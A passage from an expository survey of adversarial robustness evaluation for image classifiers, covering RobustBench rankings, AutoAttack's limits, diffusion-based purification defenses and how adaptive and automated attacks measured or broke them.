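In *VanillaBench*, the most complete recent account, Bunzel (2026) collected all 186 adversarially trained models in the four attacked tracks in July 2026. The 2021 version of the RobustBench paper had 101 entries on the same tracks.

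| Track | Entries in 2021 | Models in 2026 | Average robust accuracy | Leader's robust accuracy | Leader's accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 63 | 98 | 53.44% | 75.28% | 93.60% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 18 | 20 | 76.36% | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 14 | 38 | 32.12% | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 6 | 30 | 46.69% | 62.12% | 78.80% |

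All four leaders use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies the internal features of a network after training. If MeanSparse has a weakness that AutoAttack misses, the top figure in every track is too high.

On the main CIFAR-10 track, the best result has risen from 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network to 59.53% in 2019, 65.87% in 2020, 71.07% in 2023 and 75.28% in 2024. Most of the best networks still use adversarial training, with more data and larger architectures. The 71.07% network, for example, trained on 50 million additional synthetic images. (RobustBench has a column for extra training data, but synthetic images like these don't count.)

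Progress has since stopped, at least on the ranking, where Bunzel found no model newer than 2024. One reason may be the amount of computation needed for training. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, notes that one of the leading CIFAR-10 networks took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, which is a lot for a classifier of images only 32 pixels wide.

Other accounts of the ranking disagree with Bunzel's. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) lists ten CIFAR-10 models from a March 2026 snapshot, with a top score of 71.07%. The list is unreliable because it leaves out the MeanSparse network, credits the 71.07% to the wrong paper and gives one smaller network the score of a larger one. Wang's ranking also has different leaders on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

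### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robustness usually report a network's accuracy on unaltered images but seldom compare it with what a network can achieve without adversarial training. Bunzel made that comparison in several ways, and the table gives the gaps in percentage points. The middle column uses only the 90 models for which Bunzel found a published result for exactly the same architecture.

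| Track | Average gap to the best ordinary model | Average gap to the same architecture | Leader's gap to the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 12.01 | 7.92 | 5.90 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 7.71 | 4.04 | 3.99 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 29.47 | 13.96 | 20.95 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 17.88 | 8.52 | 12.20 |

The middle column better measures how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy. The best ordinary models often have quite different architectures from the robust ones, so the differences in the other two columns also include the benefits of a better design.

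Bunzel also estimated gaps for the remaining architectures by using similar ones as stand-ins, but at least one estimate looks wrong. Bunzel puts the CIFAR-100 leader 20.21 points below its stand-in, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. Bunzel uses the same figure for that stand-in on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. A comparable architecture reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap less than six points.

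Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on the alternative. The 2024 copy of the ranking includes an ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy and zero robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 leader's accuracy is little more than one point lower, and its robust accuracy is 75 points higher. But replacing the best ordinary model, which has 99.50% accuracy, with the leader would raise the error rate nearly thirteenfold, from 0.5% to 6.4%. Some designers try to reduce this trade-off by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. Two such combinations in the 2024 copy have about 95.2% accuracy without an attack and 68% to 70% under one.

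### Shortened tests

The full test is slow for large networks, so researchers often cut it down. Wang, who had a single graphics card, made three changes for the CIFAR experiments:

1. Leave out FAB.
2. Run APGD for 40 steps instead of 100.
3. Test a fixed random quarter of the images, or 2,500.

Wang took the first two from an earlier study of large robust networks. The argument for fewer steps is that attacks usually succeed early on vulnerable images, and extra steps achieve little on the rest. Leaving out FAB also fits Melis and colleagues' finding that it fooled standard robust networks on almost no additional images.

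An image that survives the full test takes about 9,700 passes through the network. Removing FAB and using 40 steps reduces this to about 5,800, including 5,000 for Square Attack, assuming APGD still targets nine classes. Most of the saving therefore comes from using fewer images, which brings the total down to about 15% of the original.

Wang estimates that the shortened test gives robust accuracies about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's. Three of the networks also appear in the 2024 copy of the ranking, so the results can be compared directly:

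| Network | No attack, Wang | No attack, RobustBench | Robust accuracy, Wang | Robust accuracy, RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled Kullback-Leibler loss | 92.9% | 92.16% | 67.7% | 67.73% |
| Better diffusion models | 93.4% | 93.25% | 71.3% | 70.69% |
| LAS-AT | 85.3% | 85.66% | 58.0% | 57.61% |

The differences in robust accuracy are roughly 0, 0.6 and 0.4 points, which fits the estimate. But accuracy without an attack also differs, by up to 0.7 points, and this must come largely from the choice of images, since the number of attack steps cannot affect it. For a network with 70% robust accuracy, the result on a random quarter of the test set is typically about 0.8 points above or below the result on the full set, which is more than the 0.5 points attributed to the weaker attack.

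Wang argues that this doesn't matter for comparisons, since every network faces the same settings. That is mostly right, because testing two similar networks on the same images cancels much of the sampling error, but small gains still need caution. Wang's proposed defense, which replaces a network's last layer, improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.6 to 5.6 points, but one gain on CIFAR-100 was only 0.4 points, or ten images. The new layer's output can jump, so Wang also attacked it through surrogate models, which means the settings were not quite identical.

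A much smaller sample can be misleading. The RobustBench documentation includes a quick test that runs two of the four attacks on the first 50 CIFAR-10 images, using the network trained with unlabeled data. It gives a robust accuracy of 52%, while the full test gives 59.53%. The weaker test produced the lower figure because the 50 images happened to be harder than average, so a result from a few images is not an upper bound for the whole test set.

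### Detectable changes and small images

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a Suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), Lorenz and colleagues argue that the changes AutoAttack makes at 8/255 are too large to be realistic, since simple detection programs can recognize the altered images. A real attacker would prefer something harder to notice. They also argue that results on small images such as those in CIFAR-10 don't carry over to larger ones, where the changes are easier to detect.

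The point about detection rests partly on a misunderstanding of what the ranking measures. A subtler attack that stays within 8/255 searches the same region as AutoAttack, so a network with no adversarial examples there resists both. A detector is also itself a defense, and an attacker who knows about it can try to fool the detector and the classifier together. AutoAttack is not designed to evade detection, so a high detection rate against it is weak evidence that the detector would stop an attack that is.

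The objection is stronger against the choice of 8/255. If only smaller changes would go unnoticed, a ranking at a smaller limit would be more relevant, and the order could be different. In the 2024 copy, the network ranked first has 93.27% accuracy without an attack (ε = 0) and 71.07% under attack at ε = 8/255, while the fourth has 95.23% and 68.06%. Their order must therefore reverse at some ε between 0 and 8/255.

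Resolution is also a fair concern. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks, has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. Even if each value changes by less, a detector has far more evidence. RobustBench has an ImageNet track, with half the limit, but 156 of the 186 models in 2026 were on the CIFAR tracks. Croce and colleagues found that networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to have higher robust accuracy on related image datasets, but those images are just as small, so the finding does not resolve the concern about resolution.

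Croce and colleagues themselves say that a good result on RobustBench doesn't guarantee safety in real use, because robustness to small changes is necessary but not sufficient. In an example from the project's documentation, an ordinary network was 74.4% accurate on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across the various kinds of image corruption, but not against fog.

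### Tuning a defense to the test

AutoAttack's code and settings are public and rarely change, so a designer can keep adjusting a defense until it scores well. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* shows how high such a defense could score. The paper describes a training recipe that produced networks with masked gradients every time it was tried on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, without any obvious trick such as rounding. Square Attack was partly effective against these networks, but not after the researchers combined several networks and added randomness. They estimate that the combinations come close to the best AutoAttack results on all three datasets, while keeping almost all of the original accuracy on unaltered images.

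RobustBench partly protects against this. Its second entry rule excludes the random combinations, and without randomness, Square Attack's success would probably trigger the 0.2-point warning. But both safeguards depend on Square Attack, and a designer could look for a non-random defense that stops it too.

Researchers can tune a defense to AutoAttack without meaning to. Suppose a researcher trains ten versions of a defense, all with a true robust accuracy of 60%, and AutoAttack overestimates them by anything from 0 to 2 points. The version with the best score, which the researcher publishes, is then the one AutoAttack overestimates most. The same can happen across a field when papers need a high rank to attract attention. Croce and colleagues worried about this overadaptation from the start, which is one reason they ask outsiders for attacks designed for particular defenses.

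The outside results so far are reassuring about ordinary adversarial training, where the lower figures are at most 0.13 points below AutoAttack's. But most of those come from the defenses' own creators, who used attacks similar to AutoAttack. The copy of the ranking lists the original papers as the source of 12 of the 14 lower figures. The other two, for SODEF and k-WTA, are the two large drops. Both models looked suspicious, so they are not a fair sample. For the remaining 80 defended models, the ranking lists no figure below AutoAttack's, and it doesn't record whether anyone has tried a stronger attack.

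## Randomized defenses and diffusion purification

RobustBench excludes models whose output varies from run to run, but many defenses are deliberately random. A model might add noise to each image before classifying it, or delete some pixels and fill them in again. An altered image then fools the model only with some probability, and robust accuracy becomes the average chance of a correct answer on the attacked images. The standard version of AutoAttack assumes that the chance for each image is either 0 or 1.

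To cope with noisy gradients, attackers use expectation over transformation (EoT), which averages the gradient over N runs on the same image:

(1/N) · Σᵢ ∇ₓL(x, rᵢ, y),

where rᵢ stands for the random choices in run i. Suppose one entry of the gradient is 1 on average but varies with a standard deviation of 5. An l-infinity attack uses only the sign, and with normally distributed noise a single run gives the right sign about 58% of the time. Averaging 20 runs raises this to about 81%, and averaging 128 runs to about 99%. Each step of the attack then takes N times as much computation.

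### The randomized version of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein changed AutoAttack in four ways for randomized models:

1. APGD averages its gradient over 20 runs at every step.
2. Both APGD attacks use untargeted losses, with one run each.
3. FAB doesn't run, because its images lie too close to the decision boundary.
4. Square Attack averages over 20 runs and tries only 1,000 squares.

For each image, they counted the attack that did best on average over five runs.

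The AutoAttack paper tested nine settings from three papers. En₅RN is an ensemble of five networks with internal noise. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. JEM is both a classifier and a generative model. The number after its name is how many noisy refinement steps it applies to an image before classifying it.

| Model | ε | No attack | Published | APGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
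|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| En₅RN | 8/255 | 82.39% | 51.48% | 48.81% | 45.56% |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 84.9% | 52.8% | 30.1% | 26.3% |
| ME-Net | 8/255 | 87.2% | 40.8% | 21.5% | 18.2% |
| JEM-10 | 8/255 | 90.99% | 47.6% | 11.69% | 9.92% |
| JEM-1 | 8/255 | 92.31% | 41.8% | 9.15% | 8.15% |
| JEM-0 | 8/255 | 92.82% | 19.8% | 7.19% | 6.36% |
| JEM-10 | 4/255 | 91.03% | 72.6% | 49.10% | 47.97% |
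| JEM-1 | 4/255 | 92.34% | 67.1% | 46.08% | 45.49% |
| JEM-0 | 4/255 | 92.82% | 50.8% | 42.98% | 42.55% |

AutoAttack's figure is lower than the published one in all nine settings, and more than ten points lower in seven of them. APGD with cross-entropy is the best single attack in every setting.

For the JEM models, however, Croce and Hein used the ordinary versions of the attacks, without averaging, because randomness had little influence on JEM-0. They attacked JEM-0 and reused the resulting images on JEM-1 and JEM-10, so the 9.92% for JEM-10 comes from a transfer attack. According to the published figures, ten refinement steps add almost 28 points of robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. In the new results they add fewer than four. Even that gain may only mean that some images failed to transfer, and an attack on JEM-10 itself might have removed it.

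### How diffusion purification works

The best-known randomized defenses today use diffusion models, the type of generative model behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise in many small steps. In 2022 Nie, Guo and colleagues used one as a defense called DiffPure. It first mixes the incoming image x with random noise n:

xₜ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · n.

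The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The number a starts at 1 and falls as DiffPure adds more noise. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure goes a tenth of the way to pure noise, so a is about 0.9. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels out of 255, while an attacker at ε = 8/255 can change each pixel by at most eight. The noise is meant to drown out the attacker's change so that the diffusion model restores only the picture.

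Too little noise leaves the attacker's change in place, but too much may cause the diffusion model to restore an image of the wrong class. *NADD* (2026), which proposes a new defense of this kind, calls this purification error. In experiments in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023), accuracy on unaltered images fell steadily as the noise increased, while robust accuracy rose to a peak and then fell.

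DiffPure can protect an existing classifier without adversarial training. Its published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, measured with AutoAttack, was 70.64%. This would have been among the highest figures on the RobustBench ranking if randomized models had been eligible.

### Gradients through a hundred steps

A white-box attack on DiffPure has to trace the effect of each pixel through about 100 denoising steps, each of which runs a large network. The usual method stores every intermediate result, which limited Lee and Kim to 20 steps in 40 gigabytes of memory. Nie and colleagues had instead used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backward through the denoising process. It needs little memory and is exact in theory, but its accuracy depends on a numerical solver.

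Lee and Kim computed gradients through a surrogate process that removes the same total noise as the original in fewer steps, then tested the resulting images on the full defense. They used PGD with 200 steps, averaging 20 gradients at each step. DiffPure's accuracy was 46.84% under the attack with these approximate gradients, compared with 74.38% under the attack with adjoint gradients, which were supposed to be exact.

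The robust accuracy of GDMP, another purification defense from 2022, fell much further. GDMP uses the incoming image to guide the denoising, which keeps the result similar to the original. The GDMP paper reported about 90% robust accuracy, but against attacks that ignored the purification step. BPDA, which skips that step when computing gradients, reduced accuracy to 75.59%, and an attack using surrogate gradients reduced it to 24.06%. The guidance weakened the defense, probably because it pulls the purified image back toward the attacker's version. Under the surrogate-gradient attack, accuracy was 38.44% without guidance and 6.88% with a stricter form of it.

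Lee and Kim also ran AutoAttack on DiffPure, and it left 63.60% robust accuracy, almost 17 points more than PGD. They recommended PGD with EoT for these defenses, in line with advice from a 2022 study of nine test-time defenses. They did not explain why an ensemble built around improved versions of PGD did so much worse than PGD. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, blamed unstable gradients, high memory use and randomness, but these were only part of the explanation.

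### Judging success from one run

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, traced part of the problem to how AutoAttack selects its final images. AutoAttack saves the first version of an image that the model misclassifies, then stops attacking that image. A randomized model may have made that one error by chance, so the saved image may be a poor adversarial example.

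Suppose a model misclassifies an unaltered image 10% of the time. One attack finds a change that raises this rate to 30%, and a later attack would find a change that raises it to 90%. AutoAttack checks the unaltered image and then the two altered versions, once each in that order, and keeps the first that produces an error.

| Image that AutoAttack saves | Chance of this outcome | Chance of an error when tested again |
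|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image, after a chance error | 10% | 10% |
| A | 27% | 30% |
| B | 56.7% | 90% |
| Unaltered image, after both attacks fail | 6.3% | 10% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives a 61% chance of an error when the tester runs the saved image again. The measured robust accuracy is therefore 39%, although the attacks could have produced an image that the model gets right only 10% of the time. If the tester had run each version 20 times, A would have caused about 6 errors and B about 18, making B the clear choice.

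The bias reverses if the tester just counts AutoAttack's successes without running the saved images again. Here that count gives a success rate of 93.7% and a robust accuracy of 6.3%, which is too low. This bias probably affected the MID networks in Torp and colleagues' study.

Liu and colleagues' correction evaluates each candidate image 20 times and keeps the one with the lowest accuracy. They tested it on DiffPure and on two purifiers with smaller diffusion models. The DDPM purifier, like DiffPure, adds a little fresh noise at each denoising step, and the DDIM purifier does not. These are the robust accuracies at ε = 8/255:

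| Defense | AutoAttack, one evaluation | AutoAttack, 20 evaluations | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 62.11% | 56.25% | 55.96% |
| DDPM purifier | 57.81% | 46.88% | 48.63% |
| DDIM purifier | 50.20% | 40.62% | 44.73% |

The correction raised attack success by about 6 to 11 points and brought AutoAttack roughly level with PGD. It also explains why Nie and colleagues sometimes found the randomized version of AutoAttack weaker than the standard one. But AutoAttack still took about five times as long as PGD, nearly 25 hours for the DDPM purifier, so Liu and colleagues used PGD for most of their tests. With 200 steps and 20 gradients per step, PGD reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 48.93%, close to Lee and Kim's figure.

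Kang, Song and Li had addressed a related problem within the attack itself. Their method keeps perturbing an image after the model has misclassified it, because the model may classify it correctly on the next run.

### Does the noise or the denoising protect the classifier?

Liu and colleagues then asked how much of the remaining robustness depends on the attacker not knowing the random numbers. Against their DDPM purifier, they gave the attacker the exact noise that the defense would use in the test:

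| What the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model only | 47.27% |
| Also the noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| Also the noise added while denoising | 35.25% |
| All of the noise | 16.80% |

They concluded that purification removes adversarial changes poorly and that the defense works mainly by hiding the best direction of attack. This differs from ordinary gradient masking because the randomness gives some real protection as long as the attacker cannot predict it. A change that works for one noise pattern often fails for another, and when they averaged the gradient over 128 known patterns, the resulting change was much less damaging than one made for a single pattern.

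Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, inferred the opposite, that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising. When they fixed the noise that DiffPure adds at the start, robust accuracy was 67%, against 88% with fresh noise. Alternating between three noise patterns worked as well as fresh noise. But DiffPure's accuracy without any attack is only about 90%, so an attack that leaves 88% has hardly worked, and Liu and colleagues' much stronger attacks are better evidence.

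If denoising is the weak part, training might improve it. Liu and colleagues trained the diffusion model on adversarial changes as well as noise, which raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 55.96% to 62.11% under PGD, but only from 56.25% to 58.20% under their corrected AutoAttack.

### Faulty gradients

By 2024 several groups were computing full gradients with checkpointing, which stores only the intermediate images and recomputes each denoising step when the attack needs its gradient. This fits in memory, but the recomputed steps have to match the originals exactly. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found that in existing code they often didn't.

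One fault was a rounding difference between a widely used software library and the checkpointing code, which store the time of each denoising step in different number formats. The two sets of times drift apart, and after 100 steps the error in the gradient was as large as the gradient itself. Another fault affected guided defenses such as GDMP, which use the attacker's image as both the starting point and the guide. Earlier attacks accounted only for its influence as the starting point. Kassis and colleagues also found that averaging the usual 10 or 20 gradients left a lot of noise, which kept falling until about 64 were averaged.

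With these faults corrected and a single final test per image, AutoAttack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 48.05%. Liu and colleagues had measured 62.11% with AutoAttack, but Lee and Kim's surrogate reached about 47% in 2023, so on this measure the exact gradients were no better than a good approximation. They helped more against GDMP, lowering its accuracy to 19.53%, compared with 24.53% for the surrogate. They also helped more when DiffPure classified by a majority vote over ten purified copies. Its accuracy was then 39.45% with exact gradients and 43.75% with the surrogate, a difference of 11 images out of 256.

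Kassis and colleagues also offer a theorem, which they interpret as showing that attacks turn the diffusion model itself into a source of adversarial images. The proof shows that averaging gradients over many runs estimates the gradient of the average error. That explains why EoT works on these defenses, but it gives no estimate of how much accuracy an attack will remove.

### Counting repeated attempts

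Another weakness of a single final test is that a real attacker may be able to submit the same image again, as Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *DiffHammer*. If an image fools the defense 10% of the time, one test will usually record a failed attack, but an attacker will succeed 65% of the time with ten attempts and 88% with twenty. Wang and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful if any of ten purified copies fooled the classifier.

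By this standard they measured 36.91% for DiffPure under an ordinary gradient attack, and Kassis and colleagues measured 17.19% with corrected gradients. This test can be very harsh, because Kassis and colleagues checked ten copies at each of up to 100 attack steps and stopped at the first error. A defense that errs on one purification in 500 would fail at least once in 1,000 tries about 86% of the time. They measured accuracy on unaltered images with a single purification, so there is no baseline for how many images would survive 1,000 tries without an attack.

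The choice of standard also affects which attack looks best. Wang and colleagues designed their attack to focus on the purifications that are easiest to fool, instead of averaging over all of them. With corrected gradients, it beat the ordinary attack on DiffPure by seven points when one error in ten purifications counted as success, but by only about one point, or three images, under a majority vote. The seven-point gap would be expected from an attack that targets the weakest purifications, though Kassis and colleagues dismiss it as random variation.

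Differences in scoring can also affect comparisons between papers. Kassis and colleagues report 30.86% robust accuracy for DiffPure under what they describe as Liu and colleagues' protocol, while Liu and colleagues report 56.25%. But Kassis and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of 20 final purifications failed, whereas Liu and colleagues describe using the 20 evaluations to choose the strongest image. An image that fails 10% of the time has a 90% chance of surviving one test but a 12% chance of surviving all twenty, so some of the 25-point gap probably comes from the scoring.

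### The robustness that remains

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness in these tests, so there is no single figure for how much accuracy the defenses keep under attack. The table shows Kassis and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They ran AutoAttack with corrected gradients on a larger classifier than the one in the comparisons above.

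| Scoring rule | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, one purification | 89.1% | 91.8% |
| Attack succeeds if any of 10 copies fails | 17.2% | 7.0% |
| Majority vote over 10 copies | 39.5% | 16.8% |
| Majority vote over 128 copies | 47.7% | 32.8% |

The last row is the best estimate of what purification can achieve under the usual limit, because randomness rarely changes the result of a vote over 128 copies. If each copy fails 30% of the time, more than half of ten copies will fail at once about 5% of the time, which is likely to happen at least once in a 100-step attack. With 128 copies, a majority almost never fails. The defense also did better in the last row even though the attack was stronger, averaging 128 gradients instead of 10.

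With voting, DiffPure therefore keeps roughly 48% robust accuracy, give or take about six points because the test used only 256 images. That is similar to the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network and far below the 75.28% of the RobustBench leader. Voting is also slow, since purifying 128 copies of one small image took 26.5 seconds on a data-center graphics card. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, the two defenses kept between 30% and 33% robust accuracy with a vote over eight copies.

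MimicDiffusion, a newer defense, did worse. It generates an image from pure noise and uses the incoming image only as a guide. Its designers reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but their attack left out the gradient through the guide. Kassis and colleagues included that gradient and measured 25.78% under a majority vote and 2.73% when a single error counted as failure.

Adding purification to an adversarially trained classifier does not help either. Lee and Kim tested a network that had 69.03% robust accuracy under PGD. Putting a diffusion purifier in front of it reduced that accuracy to 58.24%, and doubling the noise reduced it to 52.97%.

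## Attacks designed for one defense, and attempts to automate them

The most damaging attacks on diffusion purification came from researchers who had studied how each defense works and corrected its gradients by hand. AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every model, so it overestimates the robustness of a defense whose weakness none of the four can exploit. This is the main objection to any fixed ensemble, and the field's history supports it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defenses and adaptive attacks then break them. Such attacks evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples in 2017 and seven of nine defenses accepted at one leading conference in 2018.

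In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr and three colleagues examined thirteen more defenses from leading conferences, each chosen to illustrate a different idea, and broke them all without needing new techniques. By then almost every new defense came with an adaptive attack by its own designers, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. But the designers had often reused an attack that broke some earlier defense without changing it to suit the new one. Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the designers of all thirteen defenses, and all but one group replied and accepted that the attacks worked.

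AutoAttack also exposed some of the thirteen, including the k-WTA and Pang defenses. Others failed in ways that it does not test for.

### A detector of fragile images

One of the thirteen, from a 2019 paper called *The Odds are Odd*, tries to detect adversarial examples and reject them. It assumes that random noise disturbs an adversarial example more than an ordinary image. For each wrong class, the detector measures the predicted class's lead, which is the difference between the two logits. It then adds noise to the image many times and computes

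drop = lead without noise − average lead with noise.

If the drop is too large for any class, the detector rejects the image. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255.

The drop can be large for two reasons, as these invented numbers show. Suppose the detector rejects any image with a drop above 3.

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop |
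|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Made by PGD | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Made by an attack that minimizes the change | 0.1 | −6 | 6.1 |
| Made by PGD with gradients averaged over the noise | 60 | 45 | 15 |

PGD keeps raising the loss, so the network becomes far more confident than it is on an ordinary image. An attack that minimizes the change to the image stops at the decision boundary, where a little noise is enough to alter the network's answer. The designers had tried PGD with averaged gradients (EoT), which makes the images more resistant to noise but leaves the network's confidence abnormally high.

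Tramèr and colleagues instead aimed for an ordinary level of confidence. They took an unaltered image from another class and used PGD to make the attacked image's logits match that image's logits, by minimizing

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²,

where z gives the logits, x′ is the attacked image and x_t is the image from the other class. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A more elaborate version with ten types of noise caught 10%, because each of its tests had to be more lenient to avoid extra false alarms. When the attackers also averaged this new loss over the noise, the detector caught none of the images, although it still rejected some ordinary ones.

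AutoAttack has no logit-matching attack. FAB's images lie at the decision boundary, and APGD with cross-entropy raises the network's confidence, so the detector is likely to flag both. Tramèr and colleagues expect logit matching to fail also if the detector protects an adversarially trained network, because it is hard to make such a network produce another image's logits.

Other defenses had different weaknesses. One passed its outputs through the function log(exp(y)), which returns y unchanged in exact arithmetic but makes the gradients unstable on a computer. Removing the function broke the defense. Another was so random that it misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit an image until the defense misclassified it. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses, and that adaptive attacks "*cannot*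 be automated".

### Searching for an attack

The thirteen attacks nevertheless had many parts in common. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, collected such parts and wrote a program that looks for the best combination for each defense. It chooses among three kinds of parts:

1. **Attacks.** There are eight, including APGD, FAB and Square Attack, each with adjustable settings.
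2. **Losses.** There are five, including DLR and logit matching, in targeted and untargeted versions.
3. **Changes to the network.** The program can delete a layer, or replace it with a smoother function when computing gradients (BPDA).

The program first runs APGD with cross-entropy on altered versions of the network and keeps the version that yields the best attack. It uses this version only to make adversarial examples, which it tests on the real defense. Next it tries 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images. It tests the best 16 on 200 images and the best four on 400, and the winner becomes the first attack in the ensemble. The program repeats the search on the images that this attack could not break, until it has three attacks.

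Yao and colleagues compared this search with AutoAttack on 24 models and added BPDA to AutoAttack so that it could handle defenses without usable gradients. The table shows five of the results, with robust accuracy in percent and times in minutes.

| Defense | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, search | Time, AutoAttack | Time, attacks found | Time, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues' detector | 77.64 | 39.54 | 101 | 108 | 296 |
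| Hu and colleagues' detector | 6.25 | 3.07 | 110 | 56 | 502 |
| k-WTA, adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 5.40 | 2.31 | 95 | 146 | 828 |
| Feature scattering | 36.74 | 37.11 | 381 | 302 | 726 |
| Unlabeled data | 59.53 | 59.51 | 638 | 282 | 575 |

The largest improvement was on the detector by Stutz and colleagues, whose own adaptive attacks had left 31.6% robust accuracy. With eight attacks instead of three, the search reduced this to 26.87%. On Hu and colleagues' detector, the most successful attack was a fairly weak version of PGD. It did well because it did not make the network overconfident, which was also essential to beating *The Odds are Odd*.

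Yao and colleagues used the k-WTA network to test whether the search could succeed without a known solution. They removed the type of attack that had already reduced the network's accuracy to 0.16%, and the program found a different one that reduced it to 2.31%.

The search beat AutoAttack by at least three points on ten of the 24 models. That count slightly overstates the search's advantage, partly because Yao and colleagues had built three of the ten themselves by adding an extra obstacle, such as random rotation, to an existing network. On another, a k-WTA network at ε = 4/255, the search gained 47 points, but its attacks took 38 hours to run, compared with 2.6 hours for AutoAttack. With the normal time limit, the gain was 1.35 points.

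On the other 14 models, the attacks it found were typically about twice as fast as AutoAttack and similarly strong. But once search time is included, the program took longer than AutoAttack on all 24 models. Five of the models were highly ranked adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, and on these the search changed robust accuracy by less than 0.1 points. All the attacks it found for them were variations of APGD.

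### Building a better fixed ensemble

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, automated a different part of the work. Their method, AutoAE, builds an ensemble once, and testers can then run it unchanged on any model. It starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps with the highest value of

(newly broken images) / (additional steps).

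Suppose attack A breaks 40 of 100 images in 50 steps, B breaks 45 in 100 steps, and C breaks 20 in 40 steps. AutoAE picks A first because it breaks the most images per step, 0.8. If B then breaks 8 of the remaining images and C breaks 10, AutoAE picks C next, even though B breaks more images by itself. Scionis and colleagues later used a similar rule for their ensembles.

This rule guarantees that AutoAE's success rate is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best possible ensemble of the same candidate attacks would achieve with the same total number of steps. The proof uses the fact that adding an attack to an ensemble never breaks more new images than adding it to a subset of that ensemble.

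Suppose the best ensemble uses T steps and breaks G more images than the current one. Adding all of its attacks to the current ensemble would break at least G new images, or G/T per step on average, so at least one of those attacks must break G/T or more new images per step when added alone. AutoAE picks the attack that breaks the most new images per step, so if that attack uses t steps, it closes at least t/T of the gap G. After T steps, less than 1/e (about 37%) of the original gap remains.

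A second theorem shows that if the number of steps is unlimited, AutoAE needs on average at most four times as many steps per image as the best possible ensemble.

These guarantees are too loose to show that an ensemble is reliable. If the best ensemble could break 40% of the images, the first guarantee ensures only that the ensemble built will break about 25%. The guarantees also apply only to the model and images used to build the ensemble, and don't cover attacks outside the list of candidates.

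The experimental results are more informative. Liu, Peng and Tang built one ensemble for l-infinity attacks and one for l2, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and one adversarially trained network for each. Both ensembles use at most 1,000 gradient steps per image, compared with 1,900 for AutoAttack plus its Square Attack queries. They then ran the ensembles on 45 highly ranked RobustBench models and never got a higher robust accuracy than AutoAttack's. In 29 cases the result was lower than any previously known. (The adversarial examples also transferred slightly better between models than AutoAttack's did.)

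Most of these improvements are tiny. On 39 of the 45 models, the two methods differ by less than 0.2 points. The largest gap is 3.28 points, on a CIFAR-10 network trained for l2 robustness, and the next largest is 1.44 points, on an ImageNet network. AutoAE's ensembles, like those of Scionis and colleagues, contain only gradient attacks, so they are unreliable against models with masked gradients.

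### Spending fewer steps on hard images

*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* presents an attack that adapts to each model during the test. It runs a many-restart version of PGD, with two changes. (Yao and colleagues' Adaptive AutoAttack has almost the same name but works differently.)

An existing method chooses starting points by giving each logit a random weight and changing the image to increase the weighted sum before the main attack begins. On 11 defended models, the weights that led to successful attacks were not evenly spread. Starting by lowering the correct class's logit helped on most models, but raising it helped on some, possibly because their gradients were masked. Adaptive Auto Attack therefore uses random weights for the first round, records which ones worked, and favors similar weights in later rounds.

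The second change is to skip images that seem hard to break. Before each round, the program ranks the images by how close they are to being misclassified and skips those furthest from it. It skips none in the first round, 10% in the second, 20% in the third, and eventually 97%. The remaining images get more steps per round, rising from 25 to 50.

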